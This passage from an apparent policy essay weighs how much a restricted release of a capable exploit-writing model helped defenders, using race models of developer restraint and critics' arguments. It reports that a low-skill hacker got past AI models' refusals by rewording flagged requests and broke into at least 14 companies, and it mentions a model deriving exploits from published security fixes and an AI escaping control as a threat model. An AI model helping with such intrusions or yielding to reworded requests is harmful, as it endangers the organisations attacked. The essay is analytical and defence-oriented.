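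Defenders therefore had between four and five months before anyone could download a model that wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That was about enough time for one round of repairs. Anthropic planned to publish the details of each flaw 135 days after privately reporting it, so the details of a flaw reported on the day of the announcement would have been due on 20 August. For the skills that GPT-5.5 also had, defenders had only 16 days, although OpenAI could still monitor its users.

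Repairs can also help attackers. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 used fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to work out how to attack users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model's fastest attempt took 12 hours, while Firefox and Chrome send out updates weekly. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver, then delivering them faster. Otherwise, a programme that finds thousands of flaws will also give attackers clues to them before users receive the fixes.

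### Restraint by several developers

Holding back together is worth much more than the sum of what each developer could achieve alone. In the simple model, each additional rival that stops adds more time than the one before:

| Independent rivals still working | Average wait in months | Months added by the latest to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
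| 1 | 24 | 12 |

If the last rival also stopped, nobody would develop the capability. An agreement that leaves out one capable developer therefore loses most of its possible effect, which is a serious problem for an American agreement if Chinese companies are close behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies a race in which developers choose how much computing to devote to making their models more capable. A developer gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. With three developers, getting from automating programming to surpassing human scientists takes 18 months in the race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint interests.

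If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals partly slow down too, contrary to the premise that holding back has no effect on them. But most of the benefit still depends on a rule that binds everyone. Because computing power keeps growing, halving the share of computing spent on this research, from 50 to 25 per cent, delays the finish only from 18 to 22.1 months.

The figures are illustrative, so the direction of the result is more believable than the number of months. Gan took the 18 months and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario, and chose one setting so that racing developers would spend half their computing on research. The catastrophe in the model is an AI system escaping control, not a wave of hacking.

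In Gan's model, developers would slow to the common pace if each had to publish its findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and publishing findings about hacking would also give them to attackers. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for safety audits. It doesn't limit speed or impose penalties, so the model predicts that it won't slow the race.

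### Whether a few months matter

Some critics think restricting models is already useless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computers. He describes a hacker with little apparent skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Over more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests, and the hacker got past those refusals by rewording the requests. The case is good evidence that ordinary hacking doesn't require the latest model, or even an open one, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, whose advantage was in writing difficult exploits.

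James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks the leading cyber powers have probably had similar abilities for years, at greater expense. He thinks advanced criminals gain mainly lower costs and larger scale, while countries and gangs that lacked the skill before gain the most. If so, one American company's restraint does little to protect against Russia or China, but could do a lot to protect a hospital that a small gang would otherwise attack. Lewis offers no direct evidence of what the intelligence agencies could do.

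The Stimson Center objects that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and may draw money and attention away from better defences. It notes that the US government was restricting AI models while proposing to cut $700 million from its own cybersecurity agency. Yet it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing also spent money on defence, so restricting models and improving defences need not compete.

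A long-lasting restriction would be much harder to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium gave governments something physical to control.

People who favour restraint usually claim less than this criticism implies. Mowshowitz called the limited release necessary because it gave defenders a head start, not because he expected the secret to last. AISI similarly treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act. A few months can help a lot if defenders make the most important repairs first, even if most of the world's software is still vulnerable at the end.

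Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, has reconsidered how much the delay mattered. In early autumn he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A rush of serious flaws and reported attacks followed, which people called "Black October". In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" understates the coming disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting turbulence.

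Lambert is right that finding an exploit is only one step towards doing harm, and the disclosures in October were partly the work of defenders. But GLM-5.3 came out after more than four months of repairs, so the fact that little happened in September is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. If the repairs worked, the head start may be part of the reason so little happened.
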